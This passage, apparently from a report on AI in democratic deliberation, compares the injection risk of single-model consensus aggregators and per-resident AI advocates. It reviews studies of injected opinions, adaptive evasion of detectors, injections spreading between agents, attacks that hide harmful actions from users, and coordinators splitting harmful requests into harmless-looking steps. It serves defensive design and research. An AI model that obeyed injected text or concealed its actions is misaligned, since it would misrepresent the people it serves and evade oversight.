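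Ju and colleagues also used a monitoring model to look for the insider in the transcripts. It identified the right agent in 13% of the debates. It also flagged an agent in about 20% of the debates that had no attack, so an organiser who acted on its results would have silenced many honest participants.

In another of their tasks, the agents had to gather at any one position on a number line within ten rounds. The honest agents managed this in 46% of games without an insider and in 14% with one. The insider only had to keep the others apart, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to preserve the status quo in a process that requires agreement.

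In the number-line game, the insider did the most damage when all the honest agents could read its messages, and less when only two could. The attack had no effect when only one could. A platform could therefore limit the damage by showing each opinion to fewer advocates, although they would then also see fewer honest arguments.

Filters on incoming messages helped only partly in the debates, leaving accuracy between 32% and 46% under attack. Retraining the honest agents on examples of the attack worked far better, bringing their accuracy to 69% with the insider present, close to the 71% they reached without it. It also protected against an older attack that the retraining had not covered. However, the researchers did not let the insider practise against the retrained agents, as a determined attacker would.

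In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent read the opinions of five others and then decided alone, which is closer to an advocate's situation. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five argued for the same wrong answer. Longer arguments and more capable adversaries did more harm. The adversaries had only been told to argue for a wrong answer, which may be why a single one did so much less damage than the trained insider. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small or old by current standards.

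The threshold of three in five also matters for Sybils. If an advocate reads only a handful of opinions, a few Sybils could write most of them. The Sybils could then change real people's votes as well as cast their own.

All this evidence comes from tasks where the attacker's success is easy to score, and most of them have a right answer. An advocate's task is different because it represents someone's preferences. If the shopkeeper has told her advocate that she opposes the closure because she needs deliveries, an argument that closures attract more customers does not change what she told it. Clear instructions may therefore make an advocate harder to sway than an agent with only its own reasoning about an exam question, much as they protected Hall's ISS-style adviser. But many principals will never have mentioned the question at hand, and an advocate that has to infer their view has less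 to rely on and may be easier to sway. Nobody seems to have tested this with real principals.

It is also harder to tell when an advocate has gone wrong. If another advocate points out that delivery vans may still enter the street before 10 a.m., the shopkeeper might want hers to change its vote. A log of the discussion can show that her advocate changed its position, but only she can say whether she would have done the same.

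### How often injection works on current models

Anthropic and OpenAI test their models against prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. The most relevant tests are for indirect injection, where the attack comes through text that an agent reads. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a widely used test of this kind. It also organised a public competition in attacking AI agents this way. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper written with several AI companies and the American and British government institutes for AI testing.

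Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from Gray Swan's test. The table combines figures from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
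| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. These rates are low, but they vary by model, with a tenfold difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published the comparison and its own models did best, which is a reason for some caution, although the test comes from an outside firm.

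Opus 4.5, the model in Hall's first experiment, did much worse on an earlier Gray Swan test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and a hundred succeeded 63% of the time, so it is not surprising that a political scientist could find a working text in ten minutes. The earlier test was apparently different, so the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% does not measure how much the models have improved. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is a fairer comparison because both models took the same test.

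The software around a model can matter as much as the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a web-browsing agent, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards. With the safeguards on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. One safeguard scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another blocks dangerous actions. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards cut the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's report on the May 2026 system card.

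The second safeguard would probably not help a voting advocate much. Software can recognise that an agent is about to send a password to a stranger, but a vote for the street closure looks like what the advocate is supposed to produce, and only a comparison with the principal's wishes could show that it is wrong. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, which they are not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

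TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026 for OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Direct prompt injections succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. Someone who wants to hijack the shopkeeper's advocate usually cannot talk to it directly, so the indirect rate is the relevant one. The same model's rate on Gray Swan's test was much higher, at 20%, probably because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. Designers should therefore compare models on the same test rather than by companies' separate figures.

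The July and August results do not cover the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and in November Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Zvi reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anyone choosing a model for a real vote should look up the results for that model and version.

These percentages give only a rough idea of how many votes an attacker could hijack. If each of the town's 550 opponents had an advocate running on Opus 5, and each advocate faced one separate attack, a 0.2% rate would produce about one hijacking, far short of the 51 the attacker needs. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20% within 15 attempts would produce 110, more than twice the number needed. The higher rate is probably the better guide to a planned attack, because an attacker can set up a private copy of the same advocate, test texts on it without being limited to 15 attempts,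 and publish only one that works.

Both calculations also treat the advocates as separate targets, although 550 copies of one model reading the same proposal are closer to a single target. The same text may fool most of them or almost none. The copies differ in what each knows about its own principal. The attacker cannot test a text in advance against a memory that only the principal and the platform can read, but this helps little if the memory contains nothing about the street.

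## Testing a single model against injected text

A single-model aggregator has to read what every participant writes, so any participant can try to inject text. In *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025), Gudiño-Rosero, Contet and colleagues tested how much one injected text can change a group's written conclusion. They last revised the study in February 2026, and Gudiño-Rosero extended it in a thesis that October.

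### One altered opinion in a small group

The researchers took real opinions from the Habermas Machine study, in which groups of about five people in the UK wrote short texts on policy questions. They sampled 62 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In each group, they replaced one person's opinion with an injected text and had a model write the group's consensus statement. They used three small models: LLaMA 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B.

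To score the statements, they trained a classifier that labels a text as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. These labels count as +1, −1 and 0, and a group's *net position* is their average. Suppose the shopkeeper discusses the street closure with four neighbours. Three of the five oppose it, one supports it and one is undecided, so their net position is (−3 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5, or −0.4. The statement should oppose the closure if the net position is negative, support it if positive and take no side if exactly zero.

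The *agreement rate* is the share of statements that keep their original position after the attack. If the researchers attacked this group in 100 ways and 70 of the resulting statements still opposed the closure, the rate would be 70%.

The agreement rate treats every change as a failure, even when the model has correctly counted the opinions it read. Suppose the attacker replaces an opponent's text, and the model takes the new text for a sincere opinion in favour. The group now seems to have two people on each side, for a net position of zero. A neutral statement would correctly summarise what the model read but still lower the agreement rate. Lopsided groups avoid this problem. If all five people had opposed the closure, one changed opinion would only move the net position to −0.6, and a statement in favour would be strong evidence that the model had followed the injected text.

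Even without an attack, between 56% and 63% of the models' statements failed to match the group's net position, as did 56% of the Habermas Machine's own. A mismatch is not always a mistake, because the Habermas Machine looks for common ground and doesn't simply follow the majority. The researchers excluded these mismatches so as not to attribute them to the attack. The agreement rates therefore cover only the minority of cases in which a model's statement matched the group's net position before the attack.

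### Where the attacks did most harm

Agreement rates fell most sharply in evenly split groups, partly because one swapped opinion is enough to create a majority there, even if the model counts correctly. But the kind of wording also seemed to matter, which it wouldn't if the models were only counting opinions.

Direct orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible did the most damage. Emotional appeals, false claims of authority and invented statistics did less, although results varied a lot within each category. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues conclude that rational-sounding arguments work better than emotional ones, but a direct order is hardly an argument. Nearly all the emotional and statistical texts also included instructions on what the consensus should be, so the categories differ more in tone than in whether they contain an instruction. A simpler explanation is that the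 models treated participants' text as instructions from the operator, especially when it was worded as a plain instruction.

The claims that agreement was impossible push a statement towards neutrality rather than towards one side, which could be enough for an attacker who wants to keep the status quo.

Attacks also succeeded more often on education and environmental questions than on questions about public spending, taxation or infrastructure. The researchers sorted the policy questions into eight areas, and the sample averaged fewer than eight questions per area, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

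The researchers then compared the questions with the parties' 2024 manifestos to see which parties would benefit from a successful attack. In groups with a clear majority, attacks that favoured the positions of the Conservatives and Reform UK succeeded more often than attacks that favoured the Greens, the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, Sinn Féin or People Before Profit. The models may lean to the right under attack. The choice of questions could also explain the difference, because the parties take positions on different questions and many manifestos don't mention a given question.

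The October thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, repeats the experiment with seven models, again all small, and 35,521 pairs of statements with and without an attack. It replaces the net position with a majority rule, under which a side wins if at least half the group holds its view and fewer hold the opposite one. Every other result counts as ambiguous.

Texts in favour of a proposal turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements and 58% of opposing ones into support. Texts against a proposal turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements and 35.3% of supportive ones into opposition. All seven models did worse when the original statement was ambiguous.

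### Three layers of defence

The researchers' defence starts with GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that labels texts according to a written policy. If this detector flags an opinion, the system replaces it with a deletion notice. In the test, the detector flagged 99.31% of 10,926 injected texts and none of 753 genuine opinions.

Zero errors in 753 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%, or four residents in a town of 1,000. The researchers made the injected texts by inserting different policies into a few dozen templates, so the texts were much less varied than their number suggests. The detector's policy also forbids participants to mention AI, so a consultation about AI would need a different policy.

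The second layer converts each remaining opinion into a structured form. The classifier supplies the person's position, and a language model lists their reasons. The shopkeeper's paragraph might be reduced to the position "disagrees" and the reason "depends on deliveries". The model that writes the consensus receives only this form, so a command hidden in the original wording is less likely to reach it.

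The conversion can lose information. If the shopkeeper would accept a closure that starts at 10 a.m., the label "disagrees" hides this unless the list of reasons includes her condition. The language model may also invent reasons she never gave. The classifier matched the reference labels for 98% of 600 new opinions, but those labels came from GPT-4o, so the test does not show how often people would agree with the classifier.

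The conversion also moves the attack to an earlier step, because the classifier and the language model still read the raw text. The thesis recommends using a private model for this step, or picking one at random from a large pool, so that attackers can't test their attacks on it beforehand. The experiments used GPT-4.1 Nano as a stand-in.

The third layer is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers more than others. The researchers applied it to LLaMA, which wrote six candidate answers to each training input. An answer received a higher reward if it followed a set format, resembled the statement produced for the same group without an attack, and took the position that the group's opinions implied. The format required the model to list every participant's position and count them before writing the statement.

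### Most of the gain came from counting

In the February study, the attacks did most damage to clear majorities when they used supportive texts in groups that opposed a proposal or critical texts in groups that favoured it. The full defence raised the agreement rate to 100% in these cases but did much worse in the others. In groups with a clear majority, nearly all the remaining failures were statements that became ambiguous rather than changing sides. Without the reinforcement learning, the other two layers gave inconsistent results and sometimes did worse than no defence when the net position was near zero.

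The thesis reports the share of LLaMA's statements that changed position under attack as each layer was added. It also reports a test in which a calculator tool replaced the reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Statements that changed position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and structured opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and a calculator | 29.6% |
| Detector, structured opinions and reinforcement learning | 20.2% |

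The detector removed more than 99% of the injected texts, yet almost half of the statements still changed. The texts it missed can explain less than one percentage point of that share, so nearly all the changes must have another cause.

The most likely cause is that LLaMA is bad at working out a group's position, which it got wrong 63% of the time without any attack. (The thesis gives the same figure for the majority rule as the February study gave for the net position, so one of them is probably out of date.) The test included only cases that LLaMA had got right the first time, and a model this inaccurate will often fail on a slightly different version of the same input, so the 57.9% is a poor estimate of how often an injection succeeds. The reinforcement learning helped most because it taught the model to count.

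But once the classifier has turned every opinion into −1, 0 or +1, ordinary software can add them up instead of a language model and give the writing model the result. An injected text that the detector missed could then shift the count by no more than one person's opinion, though it might still influence the wording. The calculator test comes close to this design. Its remaining 29.6% may come partly from the model, which still had to use the tool correctly and write a statement that matched the count.

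### Evenly split groups and false alarms

Evenly split groups remained hard to protect in the February study, even after the detector had removed the injected text. One reason is that removing a single opinion can break a tie. Suppose a group has two people in favour, two against and one undecided, and an injected text replaces an opponent's opinion. If the detector deletes that text, the remaining four have a net position of +0.25, so the group appears to support the proposal even though the defence worked as intended.

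The training may also have contributed. Its instructions allowed for an ambiguous result, but the answer format offered only "agree" or "disagree", and both worked examples ended with one of these.

The thesis reports better protection, with more than 75% of ambiguous statements staying ambiguous. This partly reflects a change in measurement, because the researcher recalculated the expected result without the deleted opinion. The majority rule also counts more groups as ambiguous than net position does. For example, a group with two in favour, one against and two undecided has a positive net position, but it is ambiguous under the majority rule because neither side has half the group. The training also left out ambiguous cases, because they made the rewards unstable.

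Some errors in the thesis went against the attacker. When the injected text criticised a proposal, 21.1% of the ambiguous statements became supportive. Bad counting is a more plausible explanation than a model following injected instructions.

The defence also changed some results when nobody was attacking. In the February study, this happened in fewer than 20% of cases at most net positions, but in 55% to 80% of cases near −0.5. In a group of four, a net position of −0.5 means three people against and one in favour. That is a clear majority, so it is hard to accept Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues' description of this position as one of the most contested. A group of five can't have a net position of exactly −0.5, so the peak may depend on a small number of groups.

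The thesis gives only an overall rate of about 15% for such changes, which could hide a similar peak. Before using a defence like this, an organiser should test it on groups with no attacker and check each split of opinion separately. Otherwise the defence could overturn more honest majorities than the attacks would.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The detector scored 99.31% on texts that the researchers wrote in advance. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, and the study prints the policy it used, so a real attacker could revise a text in private until it gets past the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests web-browsing agents against this kind of revision. When an injection fails, a program rewrites it using the agent's response.

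In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. The original papers for most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Four of the defences were detectors, and an automated search that received each detector's verdict and confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. On a selection of tasks where the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

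Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many honest texts. In a consultation, this would mean deleting real people's opinions.

These results may not carry over fully to GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. Nasr and colleagues did not test it, and it reasons about a text before labelling it, whereas at least three of the four detectors were small classifiers. Two other detectors, *PIShield* (2025) and *PromptArmor* (2025), reportedly missed few injections even under adaptive attack, but their developers ran these tests, and PromptArmor faced only the five best templates from one automated tool. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests. A detector is still worth having because it stops careless attackers, but an organiser should assume that a determined one can get past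 it.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) suggests that defences last longer when they rely on something an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. In a consultation, this could be a record of who submitted each opinion.

Some manipulative text contains nothing a detector could flag. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (2025) describes factually correct but one-sided passages that shifted models' answers even when the models were told to think critically. The passages came from a database that the models searched, not from participants. But one-sided facts are normal in a consultation, and an organiser couldn't ban them without silencing honest participants.

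### Larger models and larger groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the consensus experiment with a large current model. The best ones would probably do much better, since they count more reliably and a single injection rarely works on some of them. But an attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising its approach after each failure. All three models revealed everything, Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds.

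The only defence that worked in those tests was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it. It let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can easily search for a known secret, but it can't detect a slanted consensus statement the same way because the slant isn't tied to a particular phrase.

The experiment also left out injections that humans can't read and the later steps of the Habermas Machine (the predicted rankings and the members' criticisms). A member who saw a statement that contradicted the whole group would probably object. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, which would also help them notice an attack. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses the Habermas Machine at length but still treats its security as an open question.

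In a large group, one swapped opinion has little effect on the net position. In the town of 1,000, the net position on the street closure is −0.1, and one swap moves it by at most 0.002. But a large group doesn't necessarily stop a model from following an injected instruction. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) found that one altered text among 6 to 100 was usually enough to control the output of twelve models in tasks such as summarising product reviews. Two older methods succeeded only 7.0% and 0.2% of the time with 100 reviews, so a large group may protect only against cruder attacks.

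Models also leave out opinions when summarizing the views of large groups, even without an attack. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 300 people on each of ten questions and found that model-written summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. The absence of the shopkeeper's objection from a summary of the town's views is therefore not, by itself, evidence of an attack.

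## Deciding between one model and many advocates

Injected text can corrupt a single-model aggregator as well as an AI advocate, so a designer needs to know which design makes the result harder for an attacker to change. Many advocates have a larger *attack surface* than one model, meaning more places where an attacker can feed something into the system or tamper with it. But the choice also depends on how much damage one successful attack does and how likely anyone is to notice it.

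### Entry points, damage and detection

Suppose the town uses a single model to decide on the street closure. The model reads the proposal and 1,000 submissions, and one operator guards it. If every resident has an advocate instead, an attacker can also target 1,000 stored memories, the web pages the advocates look up and any messages they send each other. But most of these entry points are much less useful to the attacker, because hijacking one advocate changes only one vote, whereas corrupting the single model can reverse the result.

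Whether an attack is noticed depends on who can compare the output with what it should have been. Only the shopkeeper knows how her advocate should vote, and an attacker can make it harder for her to find out how it actually voted. In Gray Swan's public competition, most scenarios required the attacker to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts. Attacks that got Gemini 2.5 Pro to take the harmful action also met the other criteria about half the time, compared with about a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5.

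Low and colleagues warn that misrepresentation by AI agents may be invisible to the people it affects. But an attacker who needs to hijack 51 advocates has to go unnoticed by 51 different principals. If each principal has a 5% chance of checking the vote and spotting the error, there is a 93% chance that at least one will. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one will falls to 40%. A single complaint gives the organiser a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove an attack, since advocates also misread their principals when no one has hijacked them.

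If a single model reaches a wrong conclusion, residents cannot tell from the conclusion alone, because each knows only their own view. They can check the conclusion if the operator publishes the submissions and somebody is willing to count 1,000 of them.

### Why advocates might be easier to attack

Each advocate is supposed to represent one real person, so anyone who can fake a person gains a vote. This is a serious problem, but the bots in the British vaping consultation would have misled a single model too. Organisers therefore need identity checks whether they use one model or many advocates.

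Messages between agents are a weakness that a single model doesn't have. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between agents through the material they exchange. In simulated groups of 30 agents, it hijacked 60–80% of those running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Whether such a text spreads depends on how many agents read each message (*k*) and the chance that a reader both follows the text and passes it on (*p*). One hijacked agent produces *R* = *k* × *p* more on average, and the text spreads if *R* is above 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies this formula to Claude Opus 4.6, using a 10.7% success rate from an injection test, and finds that each message would need about ten readers for the text to spread. The worst case is a forum that every agent reads. In the town, each post would have 999 other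 readers, so a *p* of just over 0.1% would be enough. The formula covers only the early spread, because later messages increasingly reach advocates that have already seen the text.

Agents do not always repeat what they read. In a small experiment in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), an attacker got one agent in a group chat to reveal a secret, but the two other agents did not repeat it. The risk that agents will repeat what they read is an argument against letting advocates talk to each other, but not against having them, because an organiser can turn off messages between them.

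Uneven protection is harder to fix. The operator of a single model can choose the most resistant one available and add filters. Residents who bring their own advocates will choose them for other reasons, and some will use old models with no safeguards. In the Gray Swan competition, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker needs only 51 of the 550 opponents, so can concentrate on the tenth with the weakest advocates. The platform could provide a well-protected advocate for everyone, but then all the advocates would have the same remaining weaknesses.

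### Why one model might be easier to attack

If a single model writes the conclusion, one injected text can decide the outcome, however large the margin between the sides. The operator can reduce this risk by running the model many times on the same submissions and accepting the most common conclusion. A text that works in 20% of runs would win a majority of 11 runs only about 1% of the time, assuming that chance alone determines which runs fail. Repeated runs do not help against a text that works nearly every time.

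A model that turns 1,000 texts directly into a paragraph also leaves no votes to recount. If investigators later find 101 fake submissions, they can delete them and run the model again, but the new paragraph may differ for reasons unrelated to the fakes. The operator can avoid this by having the model record each person's position before it writes the paragraph.

The operator's power is the hardest problem to remove. Whoever runs the single model chooses it, writes its instructions and can change either without telling the residents. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation but lists among the risks that power could become concentrated in the people who control the systems. Many advocates spread this power only if different people control them.

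### If each hijacking is independent

The arithmetic favours advocates when attacks are rarely successful and one success makes no other more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of hijacking each opponent's advocate, independently of the rest. The attacker will get 27.5 of the 550 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.1. Reversing the result takes 51, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of getting at least that many:

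P(*X* ≥ 51) = Σ C(550, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(550 − *k*) ≈ 0.000023, summed over *k* from 51 to 550.

This is about 1 in 44,000. If the town used a single model with a 5% chance of corruption, the attacker would win 1 time in 20.

At a success rate of 10%, the single model is safer. With many advocates, the attacker now hijacks an average of 55 opponents' advocates, more than the 51 needed, and wins almost three times in four, compared with one time in ten against the single model. The two designs are equally risky at a success rate of about 7.5%.

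The advocates' risk rises so steeply because, in a group of hundreds, the attacker will usually hijack a share close to the success rate. The vote is therefore fairly safe when that rate is well below 9.3% (51 ÷ 550) and almost certainly lost when it is well above.

With the closer split of 505 to 495, the threshold falls to 1.2%, and a 5% success rate would almost certainly reverse the result. The single model's risk would still be 5%, assuming a close split doesn't make the model easier to corrupt. For very close votes, then, even independent advocates can be the riskier choice.

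### When one text works on many advocates

Independence is a poor assumption when every advocate reads the same proposal. If all 550 run on one model and an injected text works on either all of them or none, the attacker has the same 5% chance of winning as against a single model, so having many advocates gives no advantage.

Real injections are less consistent than that. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, each on the model it had originally worked against, and many failed. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. But an unreliable injection is still dangerous to a large group of advocates. One that works half the time would hijack about 275 of the 550 opponents' advocates, more than five times as many as the attacker needs. Even one that works only 20% of the time would almost certainly reverse the vote, although it would usually fail against a single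 model.

Using models from different companies provides some protection, but it is limited. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks from the competition on other models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, whereas attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful text for use on other models, which may have made the attacks look more transferable.

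*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) similarly reports that injections effective against GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those effective against the weaker DeepSeek-R1. An attacker can therefore develop an injection against the strongest model and expect it to work on many of the others. Models from the same developer are especially likely to share weaknesses, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

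Models also make similar mistakes when nobody attacks them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell in exact proportion.

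How worrying these figures are depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer can change drastically with the baseline chosen and the models and questions compared. For example, a question with one tempting wrong answer would produce agreement even among unrelated models. The tests on attacks are better evidence about hijacking, while the studies of ordinary errors matter more for misreadings that no attack caused, which may not cancel out across advocates from different companies.

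### How many suppliers are enough

An attack on a single model family can decide the vote if it works on all of that family's advocates and the family serves more than 9.3% of the opponents. Several chatbots could easily be that popular. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Many people use more than one chatbot, so these are not market shares, and few of these users have an advocate that votes. But the top four would all stay above 9.3% even if the figures were scaled down to total 100%.

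A town might try to solve this by spreading its advocates across more suppliers. The table covers the case where each supplier serves the same number of opponents and has an independent 5% chance of an attack that hijacks all its advocates.

| Suppliers | Opponents per supplier | Suppliers the attacker must beat | Chance that the result changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 275 | 1 | 9.8% |
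| 5 | 110 | 1 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 55 | 1 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | 10.4% |
| 110 | 5 | 11 | 2.2% |
| 550 | 1 | 51 | 0.002% |

Splitting the advocates among a few suppliers is riskier than using one. With ten suppliers, each still serves enough of the attacker's opponents to decide the vote, so the attacker has ten chances to find the one weakness needed. Diversity helps once each supplier is so small that many have to fail together, but even with 50 suppliers, the risk is about twice that of a single model.

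The transfer results suggest that suppliers' failures would not be independent. This would make five or ten suppliers less risky than the table shows, because an attack that failed against one would be more likely to fail against the others. But it would make 110 suppliers more risky, because one text could beat many of them at once. The real difference between the designs is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

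### Experiments with groups of agents

Nobody seems to have tested attacks on both designs in the same vote. The closest experiments compare one agent with a team that divides up a task, and none of them tests preference aggregation.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested 13 arrangements of AI agents, including a single agent working alone, on harmful tasks in a web browser, on a desktop computer and in a programming environment. On the browser tasks, a single GPT-4o agent completed 10% of the harmful requests, while a coordinator with two specialist agents completed 38%. The three-agent system also did slightly better on harmless tasks (95% against 93%).

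The likely reason is that the coordinator split each request into steps that looked harmless on their own. The single agent saw the whole request and usually refused. When four specialists worked without a coordinator and could all see the goal, they completed 7% of the harmful browser tasks, but they did worse on harmless tasks, scoring 81%.

The best arrangement in one environment could be among the worst in another. On programming tasks, four agents working in a fixed sequence completed 42.5% of the harmful requests, compared with 9.4% for a single agent and 17.5% for four specialists under a coordinator. Across all three environments, a GPT-4o team completed more harmful tasks than GPT-4o alone in 27 of 36 comparisons. Hagag and colleagues state in their April preprint that teams were more vulnerable in most arrangements. The abstract of the conference version of *Architecture Matters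 for Multi-Agent Security* omits this claim and says only that architecture governs security and performance.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles, and none of the harmful programming tasks.

These results do not carry over directly to voting advocates. Each advocate sees the whole question, without a coordinator dividing it up, so the mechanism behind the 38% is absent. The attacker in the study was the system's own user, whereas someone who hijacks the shopkeeper's advocate is an outsider. The study still shows that testing a model on its own is not enough to predict how a group built from it will behave.

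Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested attacks from outside on a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the others, and another checked compliance with regulations. They tried 14 kinds of injection with 50 texts each. Injections through outside material such as documents succeeded 43% of the time, and those through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Across all 14 kinds, the success rate was 31.2%.

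They then added four defences:

- Each message carried a digital signature and a record of where its content came from.
- Filters checked everything that entered or left an agent.
- Each agent could use only the tools it needed for its role.
- A monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

Together, these cut the overall success rate to 4.2%. (The rates for the separate categories average about 3.2%, so there is probably an error in one of the figures.)

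The reduction is large, but the defences faced a fairly easy test. The attack texts did not adapt to them, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are all old. Paul and Nandy, who presented the study at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also did not run the same attacks against a single agent. The study therefore does not show whether six agents are worse than one.

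The defences would also work differently in a vote. A signature can keep an outsider from posing as the compliance agent, but on a public platform anyone with an account could get a valid signature, and a hijacked advocate would still have its own.

Another comparison is slightly more favourable to central control. In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested indirect injection on teams of four agents in areas such as law and healthcare, using ten models that are now old. The attack succeeded 27.4% of the time on average when a coordinator directed the work and 56.4% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Kavathekar and colleagues still call the coordinator a single point of failure, because an attacker who takes it over can affect everything the other agents do.

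### Combining the two designs

For a yes-or-no question such as the street closure, the most promising compromise is probably to keep the advocates but have them vote without free discussion, with software adding up the votes. This removes the messages through which one hijacked advocate could influence the rest, and it leaves votes that anyone can recount. An attacker can still influence the advocates through the proposal, the web or the model's supplier.

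*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared voting after a debate with taking the majority of separate answers. Three copies of a model answered the same question, and the researchers gave some of them a passage with false information.

When only one copy had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote without debate. On questions of moral judgement, debate lowered accuracy by 7–12 percentage points because the misled copy persuaded others that would have outvoted it. Debate helped when two or all three copies had read the passage, recovering up to 24 points, although one of the three models benefited much less consistently than the others.

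Hijacking a small minority of the advocates, 51 of 1,000, is enough to change the outcome of the street vote. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that the town should then prefer a plain count without discussion. The comparison is imperfect, because their questions had correct answers and the residents' preferences do not. Without discussion, the shopkeeper's advocate may also never learn that delivery vans could still enter before 10 a.m. The organiser could collect such facts in advance and give every advocate the same fixed document, but a false or injected passage in it would reach them all.

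It is also easy to warn the advocates that outside information may be unreliable. In the experiment, a one-sentence warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points when all three copies had read the false passage, and it did not significantly reduce accuracy when the information was true.

A single model can offer much of the same protection if it labels each submission separately and ordinary software counts the labels. Someone who hides an injection in their submission then gains no more than they would by lying about their position. An injection in the proposal could still affect every label if the model reads the proposal with each submission, and the operator keeps all the power that comes with running the model.

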